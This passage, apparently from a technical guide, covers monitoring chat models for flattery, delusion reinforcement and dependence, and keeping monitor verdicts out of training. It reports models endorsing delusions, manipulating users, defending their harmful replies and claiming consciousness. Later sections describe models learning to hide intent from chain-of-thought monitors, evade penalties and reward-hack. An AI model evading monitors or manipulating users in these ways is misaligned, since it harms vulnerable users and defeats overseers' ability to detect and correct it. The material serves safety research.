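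Changing the model had a clearer effect on which errors the reviews found. One fresh-session Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 7 to 22 percentage points. In the mixed pair, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64; both found 35 of the same errors.

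If the two monitors in the mixed pair had missed errors independently, they would have found about 64% of the errors. They found fewer, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses, by the formula for two monitors with different miss rates. That is lower than most correlations between models on other tasks, but some errors were evidently hard for both.

The mixed pair's extra coverage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from using two different models. On the 29 pieces of work where all the sessions succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference too small to be significant. The first Claude run also found unusually many errors, 56 compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

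There are further reasons for caution. Song wrote both papers alone. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. An automatic matcher decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. All the material was in Korean, but in the first run 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews were in English, which may have lowered their scores.

The results also varied by type of work. Claude did best on code, while all six cross-model conditions beat all four same-model conditions on the tutorials. None of the tasks involved a user who hoped for a particular answer, so the experiments don't show how a fresh session affects sycophancy.

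### How earlier messages change replies to delusional beliefs

Other researchers have measured the effect of conversation history directly by giving models the same message with and without the preceding conversation. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) used a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. By the end, GPT-5 Instant had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious.

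The researchers gave five models twelve test messages with none of this history, with its first 50 turns, and with all 116 turns. The messages covered topics such as stopping medication or hiding beliefs from a psychiatrist. People rated the replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky and protective behaviour, without knowing which model had written them.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. When asked about consciousness, GPT-4o denied being conscious if it had no history, but described itself as an emergent mind if it had the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 with no history.

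By contrast, the risk scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant stayed low, and their replies became more protective as the history grew. They often referred to the earlier exchange to correct it. For these models, the history was evidence that Lee was unwell, and removing it would have made their replies less protective.

A fresh context can help or hurt, depending on the model, and it doesn't guarantee a sound answer. When a message with no history described the user's reflection as a malevolent entity, GPT-4o suggested contacting a paranormal investigator, and Grok said the haunting was real and prescribed a ritual. A developer should test how a judge model handles such claims without any history before using it to check another model.

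After the full history, the researchers also told the model that they were testing it, described documented cases of harm and asked it to evaluate its own conduct. GPT-4o had no way to tell that GPT-5 Instant had written the replies. It defended them and said it had consistently supported the user's wellbeing.

Nicholls and colleagues used one fictional user and collected only one reply to each message at each length. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 passages from the coded chat logs, most close to 20 messages long. They came from real transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm. At each user message, the model under test received the original transcript up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored and discarded the reply, then continued with the original conversation, so every model faced the same history.

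GPT-5.1 scored each reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The scoring method had agreed with human labels 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. Newer and larger models were not better on every behaviour.

Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored only 50.3% when it answered again. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the passages. If a model gives a harmful reply half the time and researchers keep only those replies, the same model will give harmful replies about half the time when it answers the same messages again. The original conversations may also have included saved memories and standing instructions that the replay lacked.

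The effect of history is easier to interpret, because the researchers compared replies by the same model. When they placed 350 more messages from the same conversation before the passage, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm by a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. In a separate analysis that controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the behaviour, Moore and colleagues found that each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and behaviour such as romantic attachment by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The judge also read the preceding messages, so a longer history could have affected the scoring as well as the replies.

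These results fit GPT-4o's decline in the study of Lee, but not GPT-5.2's improvement, since GPT-5.4 became more likely to show delusional behaviour as the history grew. This may be because Lee's conversation escalates steadily to claims that a careful model could easily recognise as signs of illness, while real conversations contain long stretches of ordinary talk, jokes and practical work, and their warning signs may be less obvious.

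Both studies presented the earlier replies as the model's own. The history may have less influence on a separate instance that receives the transcript as a document to assess, but neither study measured this.

### What to show the outside reader

A developer can give the judging instance the reply alone, a neutral summary of the conversation, or the full transcript. Removing the conversation history prevents it from influencing the judge, but also hides harm that only shows across several messages.

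| What the reader gets | What this removes | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One reply or claim | Earlier praise and arguments | Escalation, repetition and the user's situation |
| A neutral summary | Most of the persuasive wording | Anything the summary leaves out |
| The full transcript | The experience of having taken part | Patterns that the chat model's wording explains away |

Checking a single claim with a separate instance works well when the claim is factual and the instance can judge it in isolation. Whether chronoarithmics can break encryption doesn't depend on how Brooks felt about it or how long he had worked on it. A separate instance can also judge the electrician's theory without the influence of nine messages of praise.

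The man with the silent sister is a harder case. A reader who sees only the last reply, a draft text cutting off contact with her, would probably find it acceptable. Some people have good reasons to avoid their relatives, and nothing in the draft shows that the chat model supplied most of his reasons. Extracting a claim to check doesn't help much either, because nobody outside the family can say whether his sister resents him.

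A judge that sees a reply without the earlier messages can also raise false alarms. A reply telling the user that they are the chosen one may come from a fantasy game that both sides understand as fiction. But the earlier messages can also mislead a judge. In *DelusionEval*, one Qwen model often excused harmful replies as role-play or metaphor in its written reasoning. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but decided that it was "alive" within the story through the user's love, though the user may not have seen it as a story.

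A summary keeps some of the sequence and removes most of the wording, but its value depends on who writes it. In the sister's case, the chat model might write that she has been distant and has turned their mother against him, and that he has decided to step back. This presents his suspicions as facts, and a fresh reader would have no reason to question them. A better summary would record that she missed two texts and then explained that work had been frantic, and that he suspected hostility. It would also record that the model supported his suspicion, dismissed her explanation and then drafted a message cutting off contact.

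The second summary makes the problem obvious because its writer had already noticed the pattern. A summariser with the same blind spot as the chat model would probably leave out the dismissed explanation. A fixed form reduces this risk. It could have separate entries for what the user reported, what evidence pointed the other way, what the chat model asserted and how the user's plans changed, each with a short quotation. The developer can then ask people who have read the full conversations to check the summaries, and count how often something important is missing.

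A separate instance that reads the full transcript can see both the repetition and the evidence that the model explained away. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes such a monitor, which looks for one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.1 assesses each user message and each reply in turn, with all the preceding dialogue. It makes several independent passes, though these will tend to share its blind spots.

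Rereading the whole conversation after every message takes a lot of compute. A conversation of 200 messages averaging 250 tokens contains 50,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads it from the start after each message processes about 5 million without caching. A monitor that reads the conversation once at the end processes only the 50,000, but its warning may come too late to help the user.

The separate instance should receive the transcript as quoted text in a new request, with neutral names for the two speakers, rather than as its own conversation. Even then, the chat model's arguments can persuade it, as Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded Anthropic's monitor.

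The best choice depends on how much of the harm is visible in a single reply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader who sees one reply catches 80% of the harm visible there and 10% of the harm that lies in the sequence, while a reader of the full transcript catches 60% of both because the history sometimes persuades it. If a share s of harmful conversations is visible in a single reply, the two readers do equally well when

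0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.6,

which gives s = 0.71. Below that share, the full transcript is the better choice. If half of the harm is visible in a single reply, the isolated reader catches 45% of harmful conversations and the transcript reader 60%. Using both and escalating whenever either raises a concern would catch 78% if their misses are unrelated within each kind of harm, though reviewers would also have to deal with both readers' false alarms.

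Running the isolated reader and the transcript reader separately also makes their disagreements useful. If the isolated reader rejects a claim that the transcript reader accepts, the earlier conversation may have persuaded the transcript reader, or it may contain an innocent explanation, such as a game. If only the transcript reader objects, the harm probably lies in the sequence of messages, and the reviewer should read the conversation from the beginning.

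## Running the monitor in a live service

A monitor's result can help a user only if it arrives before they act on the chat model's reply. Whether it arrives in time depends largely on where the monitor runs. It can check replies on their way to the user, check stored transcripts afterwards, or run on the user's device or in their browser.

| | Between model and user | Reading transcripts afterwards | On the user's side |
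|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The conversation so far, the new reply and the developer's instructions | Whole conversations, and several from one account if the service stores them | Whatever appears on the user's screen |
| Delay | Adds to the wait for every reply | Minutes to days | A moment after the reply appears |
| What it can do | Change, replace or withhold the reply | Alert a reviewer, restrict the account or affect later conversations | Warn the user |
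| Who controls it | The developer, or a company that builds on the model | The same companies | The user, or whoever supplies the software |

In the conversation about the silent sister, a monitor between the model and the user could withhold the text message that cuts off contact. A monitor that reads transcripts overnight could use the whole conversation, but by then the man may have sent the text. A monitor in his browser could warn him at any point, without the developer's permission and independently of the developer's satisfaction scores. But it couldn't read the saved memories or standing instructions behind the replies, and he could switch it off if he disliked its warnings.

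The developer can also send each reply immediately and check it in parallel, so that the verdict affects the next reply. When harm builds up over ten turns, intervening one turn late usually does little extra harm. Making the user wait for the check is easier to justify when a single reply could be dangerous, for instance to someone who is suicidal.

When a misuse monitor blocks a request, it can show the attacker what to rephrase. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), says that for this reason, using Claude's self-assessment to block requests in real time cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. A user whom the chat model is flattering isn't trying to get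 past the monitor, so there is less reason to hide the monitor's response from them.

### A supervisor with its own instructions

*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor called SHIELD that sits between the model and the user. SHIELD is an ordinary language model with instructions separate from the chat model's. It reads the user's message and the chat model's reply, then returns either a marker meaning "no intervention" or a short warning.

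The instructions describe five kinds of problem:

- emotional over-attachment, such as a companion claiming real feelings or presenting itself as irreplaceable
- failure to keep appropriate boundaries
- role-play of abuse, coercion or crime
- manipulation that prolongs the conversation, such as making the user feel guilty
- encouraging the user to withdraw from other people

The researchers used language models to write 100 prompts, 18 for each category and 10 ordinary technical questions. Five chat models from different companies answered them, and one of the researchers, who had experience as a psychotherapist, labelled 64 of the 498 usable exchanges inappropriate. With Meta's Llama 4 Scout as the monitor, SHIELD caught 38 of the 64 (59.4% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate exchanges (94.9% specificity). The second count leaves out one exchange whose check failed for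 technical reasons.

The choice of monitoring model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 45.3% of the inappropriate exchanges. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built specifically to classify unsafe content, flagged nothing, perhaps because it looks for more overt hazards. It still classified 87% of the exchanges correctly, because 87% were appropriate, while SHIELD with Llama 4 Scout classified 90% correctly. Overall accuracy therefore would not have shown that Llama Guard 4 missed every inappropriate exchange.

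Llama 4 Scout was also one of the five chat models. It caught six of its own ten inappropriate replies, about the same share as it caught overall, but ten is too few to rule out that it is more likely to miss its own.

Ben-Zion and colleagues say SHIELD reduced inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%, but they counted every reply that SHIELD caught as removed. No users saw the warnings, so the test measured how well SHIELD detects inappropriate content and not whether it protects users. The test also used single exchanges, which can't show dependence or isolation developing over time.

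### Warnings on the user's side

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) tested whether warnings change what people do. In the study, 150 people used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. On 10 of the 28 turns, hidden instructions told GPT-4o to manipulate the user. For example, it praised a hotel with lower ratings and a higher price as "a boutique gem" and described the alternative in one plain sentence.

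A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, checked each exchange for flattery, bias towards a brand, claims of human experience, unrequested topics and harmful advice. In two of the five groups, when the monitor detected one of these, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and a question prompted the user to reconsider. The table shows how often each group followed the manipulative suggestions.

| Group | Suggestions followed |
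|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no help. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. Each group had only 30 people, so the study doesn't show that dismissable warnings work better than the other kinds.

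The warnings changed people's choices without making them noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Across the groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants followed 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. A developer that relies on users to report flattery will therefore miss most of it.

The monitor's labels matched the script on 92% of turns when the researchers chose it from nine candidates, but on only about 80% in the experiment. People in the dismissable-warning group received about 13 warnings each, about 4 of them on turns with no planned manipulation. GPT-4o didn't always follow the script, but when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found manipulation in only 2% of the turns meant to be neutral, so most of the warnings on those turns were probably false alarms.

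Frequent warnings may have made people wary of everything the model suggested. The compliance figures cover only manipulative suggestions, so they don't measure whether people also rejected good advice. People also didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it, and they might be more careful, or more attached to the chat model's advice, when the decision is real.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

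In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that can pass individual ChatGPT messages to a different model. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying the switch is temporary and applies to "sensitive and emotional topics". According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI had first presented routing as a safeguard for acute distress. The first version used slower reasoning models. By October, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described sending some of these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, to provide help faster.

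ChatGPT can also carry warning signs from one conversation into another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time. OpenAI says these summaries and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39% in multi-conversation tests on suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, which could have risen from 40% to 56%, for example, or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that could affect later conversations.

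OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a third system, which can alert an adult the user has nominated if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. When automated monitoring detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small trained team then decides whether to send a brief alert.

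OpenAI runs a separate monitor for companies that build on its models. It checks whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, is following the user's instructions. The monitor covers requests through OpenAI's newer Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only when the request uses certain methods of preserving context. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, although other safety checks do. A companion app that uses the older API therefore doesn't get this monitoring. Even on the Responses API, the monitor checks for actions such as destroying data, not for flattery.

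Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Claude models that run as classifiers during conversations and look for particular violations of Anthropic's rules. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, or occasionally stop the reply. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for problems that appear only across an account's interactions.

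Both companies offer some business customers zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing checks on this traffic assess each interaction separately. A chat request usually includes the conversation so far, so these checks could still catch a pattern within one conversation, but not one that develops over several. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that would detect patterns across interactions and send the company a narrow safety signal, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports.

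Anthropic initially took the opposite approach. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, though some customers have a temporary exemption. Customers that use its other models with zero retention keep their existing terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* then offered an alternative in which automated systems look for patterns in records that stay in the customer's own cloud storage. These systems send their flags to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The alternative entered public beta in November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

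That arrangement suits a bank looking for stolen passwords. It would work less well for harmful interaction patterns, because the company behind a companion app would receive the warnings about its own product. Ben-Zion and colleagues expect many such companies to resist monitoring, since these companies often design their products to keep users engaged.

None of these descriptions lists flattery or growing dependence as a trigger for a response. The most detailed ones concern suicide, violence and misuse. The descriptions also don't show how well the systems work. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that outside testers found promised protections for teenagers didn't work as described.

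### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

In SHIELD's test, about one exchange in eight was inappropriate, and 38 of its 60 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 63.3%. Severe harm is much rarer in live conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and SHIELD judges each conversation once, with the same error rates as in the test. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 594 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 5.1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about 50,900. The positive predictive value would be

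594 / (594 + 50,900) ≈ 1.2%.

Even at the favourable ends of the confidence intervals for both sensitivity and specificity, only about 2% of flags would be correct.

A second reviewer can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, reads every flagged conversation and its errors are unrelated to SHIELD's. It confirms about 475 of the 594 correct flags (80%) and about 1,020 of the 50,900 false ones (2%). Of the flags it confirms, 32% are correct.

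This calculation depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. The formula for harm that both monitors miss also applies to false alarms. With false-positive rates of 5.1% and 2% and a correlation of 0.3, both monitors wrongly flag 1.03% of harmless conversations, about ten times the 0.1% expected if their errors were unrelated. The second reviewer then confirms 20% of SHIELD's false alarms instead of 2%. The errors could be correlated if, for example, both models misclassify affectionate role-play as emotional dependence.

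The table shows the results per million conversations, assuming the same correlation for harmful and harmless ones. The last column shows how many people a service with a million conversations a day would need on duty at all times if each flag took five minutes to review.

| Monitoring | Correct flags | False flags | Correct share | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD's rates alone | 594 | 50,900 | 1.2% | 179 |
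| Second reviewer, unrelated errors | 475 | 1,020 | 32% | 5 |
| Second reviewer, correlation of 0.1 | 495 | 4,100 | 11% | 16 |
| Second reviewer, correlation of 0.3 | 534 | 10,250 | 5% | 37 |

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible even for models from different companies. Claude and GPT-5.4 came close to it in Song's experiments, though that correlation was in missed errors in documents rather than false alarms. A developer can test for this by giving the second reviewer 500 of the first monitor's known false alarms. The reviewer should confirm about 10 of them if the two models' errors are unrelated, and about 100 if the errors correlate at 0.3.

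The second reviewer can't recover the 406 harmful conversations that SHIELD never flagged. They make up about one in 2,300 of the unflagged conversations, so reviewers who read a random sample would rarely find one.

### Thresholds and scores that build up

Raising the threshold is a simpler way to reduce false alarms, but it also loses correct flags. SHIELD gives a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers varied its instructions instead. When the instructions named the five categories without explaining them, false alarms fell from 22 to 11, but the number of inappropriate replies caught also fell, from 38 to 19. The positive predictive value stayed at 63.3%.

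A monitor that scores each conversation would allow more adjustment, because its threshold could be changed. If its scores followed bell curves and it matched SHIELD's error rates at one threshold, its d′ would be about 1.9. When one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, reducing false positives to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 10%, but the monitor would catch only 11% of harmful conversations. A second reviewer with unrelated errors does much better on both measures.

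Checking every reply also makes a false alarm more likely in longer conversations. If a monitor with SHIELD's 5.1% false-positive rate checked 20 harmless replies, and its errors were independent across replies, it would flag at least one of them 65% of the time. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per conversation, using conversations as long as the ones in their service.

Instead of flagging a conversation because of one reply, the monitor can keep a running total:

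S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

where x_t is the score for turn t and k is a small amount subtracted every turn, so that isolated doubtful replies fade away. Suppose a mild problem scores 1, a harmless turn scores 0, k is 0.3 and the monitor flags a total above 2. In the conversation about the sister, the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth replies are mild problems. The total stays at 0 until the fourth turn, then goes to 0.7, 0.4, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.5. The monitor therefore flags the conversation at the eighth turn, two turns before the chat model drafts the text that cuts off contact. A conversation with one mild problem every five turns would never get above 0.7.

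A running total still depends on the monitor recognising each mild problem in context. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) found in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* that reading the whole conversation can matter a great deal. They compared malicious users who made a harmful request all at once with those who spread it over several turns. Spreading out the request raised GPT-5 mini's harm score from 0% to 14.4% and a small Llama model's from 9.9% to 86.4%.

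### Choosing a response

How certain the monitor needs to be depends on what happens after a flag. Let p be the probability that a flag is correct, B the benefit of responding to a correct flag and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

If a timely warning does 50 times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the service should warn the user whenever p is above about 2%. SHIELD's flags, at 1.2%, would fall just short. If alerting a relative does only twice as much good when correct as harm when wrong, p must be above 33%. Even the independent second reviewer's flags would fall just short, so a person should check them before the service alerts a relative.

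The least visible response is to steer the chat model's next reply. Guo and colleagues trained a separate monitor, TrajSafe, to do this while leaving the chat model unchanged. Before each reply, TrajSafe can do nothing or tell the chat model to ask about the user's aims, adjust its answer, redirect the conversation or refuse. Half of TrajSafe's training reward came from preventing harm and half from restraint. It earned the full restraint reward with harmless users only if it never intervened, and with malicious users if it intervened once or twice, but lost some of that reward if it intervened more often.

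For sycophancy, the developer would need to change this rule, because a well-meaning user can still be in a harmful conversation. In the sister's case, a monitor could prompt the chat model to bring up her explanation about work before drafting anything. But a chat model trained to please might add one balanced sentence and then continue as before.

Changing the model can have a larger effect, but the new model may have the same blind spot if the same company trained it with a similar reward. The earlier replies may also influence it, as they did GPT-4o in the experiments on delusional conversations. If the service switches models for only one message, the user could get a cautious answer and then more flattery. Developers should test the replacement on real flagged conversations, with the full history.

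Users may also object if the service changes the model without telling them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* describes mixed reactions to the routing and to new parental controls. ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, and a short notice in the interface would be more open. The service shouldn't rely on the chat model to explain the change, because it may invent what happened, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks.

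People can catch some of the monitor's mistakes if they have time to read the context. OpenAI aims to finish reviewing possible Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour, according to IT Brief UK. A review team needs spare capacity to meet such a target, because a backlog grows whenever flags arrive faster than people clear them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages.

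Stopping a conversation or closing an account makes more sense when a user is misusing the chat model than when the model has harmed the user. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot may experience a sudden ban as a loss, and may move to a service with no monitor.

### Privacy and wrong interventions

Monitoring for slow-building harm needs more personal data than checking for a banned request, because the evidence may be spread over weeks of intimate conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows the company to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent misuse, but many users have probably never read it.

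Developers can limit who reads the conversations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. A month is long enough for a monitor to find patterns across several conversations, but dependence can take longer to develop.

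A service could also store only the running score and delete the text. This would reveal much less, but reviewers couldn't check whether an old score was justified. A score that marks someone as emotionally dependent is also sensitive in itself, because an advertiser or an unscrupulous companion app could use it to find people who are easy to influence.

Running the monitor on the user's own device would avoid sending conversations to another company. AI Watchdog uses a model with publicly available parameters so that a smaller version could eventually run locally, but in the experiment the monitor ran on the researchers' own server. AI Watchdog also recommends independent audits of the monitor, because software that can steer people away from bad advice could also steer them towards a product.

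The harm done by wrong interventions is harder to count. With the independent second reviewer, 1,020 people per million conversations would receive an unnecessary response, 475 would receive a justified one and 525 harmful conversations would go unanswered. Most people would probably accept that balance if the response is a note that users can dismiss. It would be much harder to accept 1,020 unnecessary calls to relatives, since some of those relatives may be the reason the user was seeking help.

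The Trusted Contact feature reduces this risk by letting users choose the contact, requiring human review and keeping transcripts private. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend* reports that OpenAI concedes an alert may not reflect what someone is going through. People who fear an alert may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, which would make them harder to help and remove the evidence the monitor needs.

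Asking for consent protects privacy but leaves gaps, because someone who believes a chat model has revealed a secret truth to them may be the least likely to let anyone else read the conversation. For these users, a developer could still run automatic checks and show private warnings. It could ask for separate permission before involving another person, except when there are signs of immediate danger.

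## Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training

A live monitor gives its developer a growing collection of conversations marked as harmful. The obvious use for them is to train the next chat model to avoid such conversations. This may well reduce the harm, but the monitor is then no longer held out from training.

### How verdicts reach training

A monitor's verdicts can influence training when developers use them to penalize flagged replies, filter the training data or choose between versions of a model. Even if the monitor is never connected to the training code, its verdicts can influence training when staff look at the flag rate, change the data or the reward weights, and keep retraining until the monitor stops flagging replies.

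An invented example shows how strongly each route selects for harm the monitor misses. In the earlier example of a reward with a small bonus for harm, training raised the share of harmful replies from 1% to 4.3%. Suppose a monitor always flags the kinds of harm in 70% of those replies and never flags the other 30%. A penalty subtracts one point of reward for each flagged reply. A filter leaves the flagged kinds as common as they were before training. If flag rates vary between versions of the model with a standard deviation of 10%, keeping the least-flagged of ten versions cuts flagged harm by about 15% and leaves the rest unchanged.

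| Use of the verdicts | Harmful replies | Share of them the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 30% |
| Keep the least-flagged of ten versions | 3.9% | 34% |
| Five rounds of adjustment, each as effective as that choice | 2.6% | 50% |
| Drop flagged replies from the training data | 2.0% | 66% |
| Ten rounds of adjustment | 1.9% | 70% |
| Penalise flagged replies | 1.4% | 98% |

Using the monitor's verdicts as a penalty selects most strongly for harm the monitor misses, and using them once to choose between versions selects least. Ten rounds of adjustments by staff select about as strongly as a filter. The methods that select most strongly also remove the most harm, so developers are tempted to use them. But with the penalty, flags fall by more than 99% while harmful replies fall by only 69%, so the drop in flags greatly overstates the improvement.

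Harm the monitor misses can grow in response to the monitor, although the example also assumes that it doesn't. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and used GPT-4o mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. Filtering often reduced harm. But in conversations resembling therapy, some borderline cases passed the filter, and the model still learned from them to encourage harmful behaviour. In a travel-booking task, filtering stopped outright lies about bookings, but the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

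In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared penalties and filters, mainly on a coding task where a small model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but made the model more likely to learn to evade the monitor. Light, infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. When the monitor was a probe, filtering kept the model's activations from drifting away from the patterns the probe recognised, though some runs still ended in cheating that the probe missed. When the monitor was a language model, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

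The same researchers also built a medical chat task, closer to the subject of sycophancy. Each patient's question came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned full reward for matching a doctor's answer and half for agreeing with a mistaken patient. It became sycophantic, although it could have earned more by being right. A penalty based on a simple probe didn't help, but one based on a language model helped somewhat. The researchers then lowered the monitors' thresholds, added easier questions, and either used a stronger language model or switched the probe from penalising replies to filtering them. Sycophancy fell to about the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing with mistaken patients, with little or no loss of performance. Training against a monitor can therefore work on a chat task, but the researchers could confirm that it had only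 by using the doctors' answers.

Choosing between finished models is a weaker form of selection for a reason that MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains with invented numbers. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce a safe model, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If unsafe models can easily learn to pass, adding the test to the reward leaves the chance of a safe model at about 10%. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and starts again with another method, the chance that a passing model is safe is

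(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The calculation assumes that each new model is an independent draw. One commenter objected that training methods tend to succeed or fail together. Discarding models is also expensive, since only 18% would pass and a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average. Most developers would probably repair the failed model instead and test it again. Each verdict would then guide the next repair, which is a stronger form of selection than discarding failed models.

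### Penalising what a monitor finds in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can reveal an intention that the answer hides. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a more capable reasoning model during training on coding tasks and caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

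OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less often and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating that remained, because the model had learned to hide its intent. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

The monitor in this experiment read only the model's reasoning, not its actions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a comment arguing that a monitor able to see both might have made honest work the easier option. OpenAI chose the design to study pressure on the reasoning alone, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a monitor that sees both.

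*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the reward into one part for the answer and one for the reasoning, and classifies the two as aligned, unrelated or in conflict. It predicts that reasoning becomes less readable when the parts conflict, and its experiments supported this. By that test, a penalty for reasoning about how to please the user is risky if the rest of the reward still favours pleasing replies, because the model can earn both parts of the reward by flattering the user without mentioning it in its reasoning. Removing the bonus for flattery before adding the penalty would avoid the conflict.

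Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a model answered customers' questions about a product defect it could see in internal engineering data. A monitor read the model's private reasoning but not its answers. In scenarios where the model deceived customers both before and after further training, that training raised the share of deceptive replies the monitor recognised from 38.6% to 92.6%.

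### Training runs that graded the reasoning by accident

A developer can decide to keep something out of training and still fail to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training, and unclear priorities had led to exposure in Claude Opus 4.

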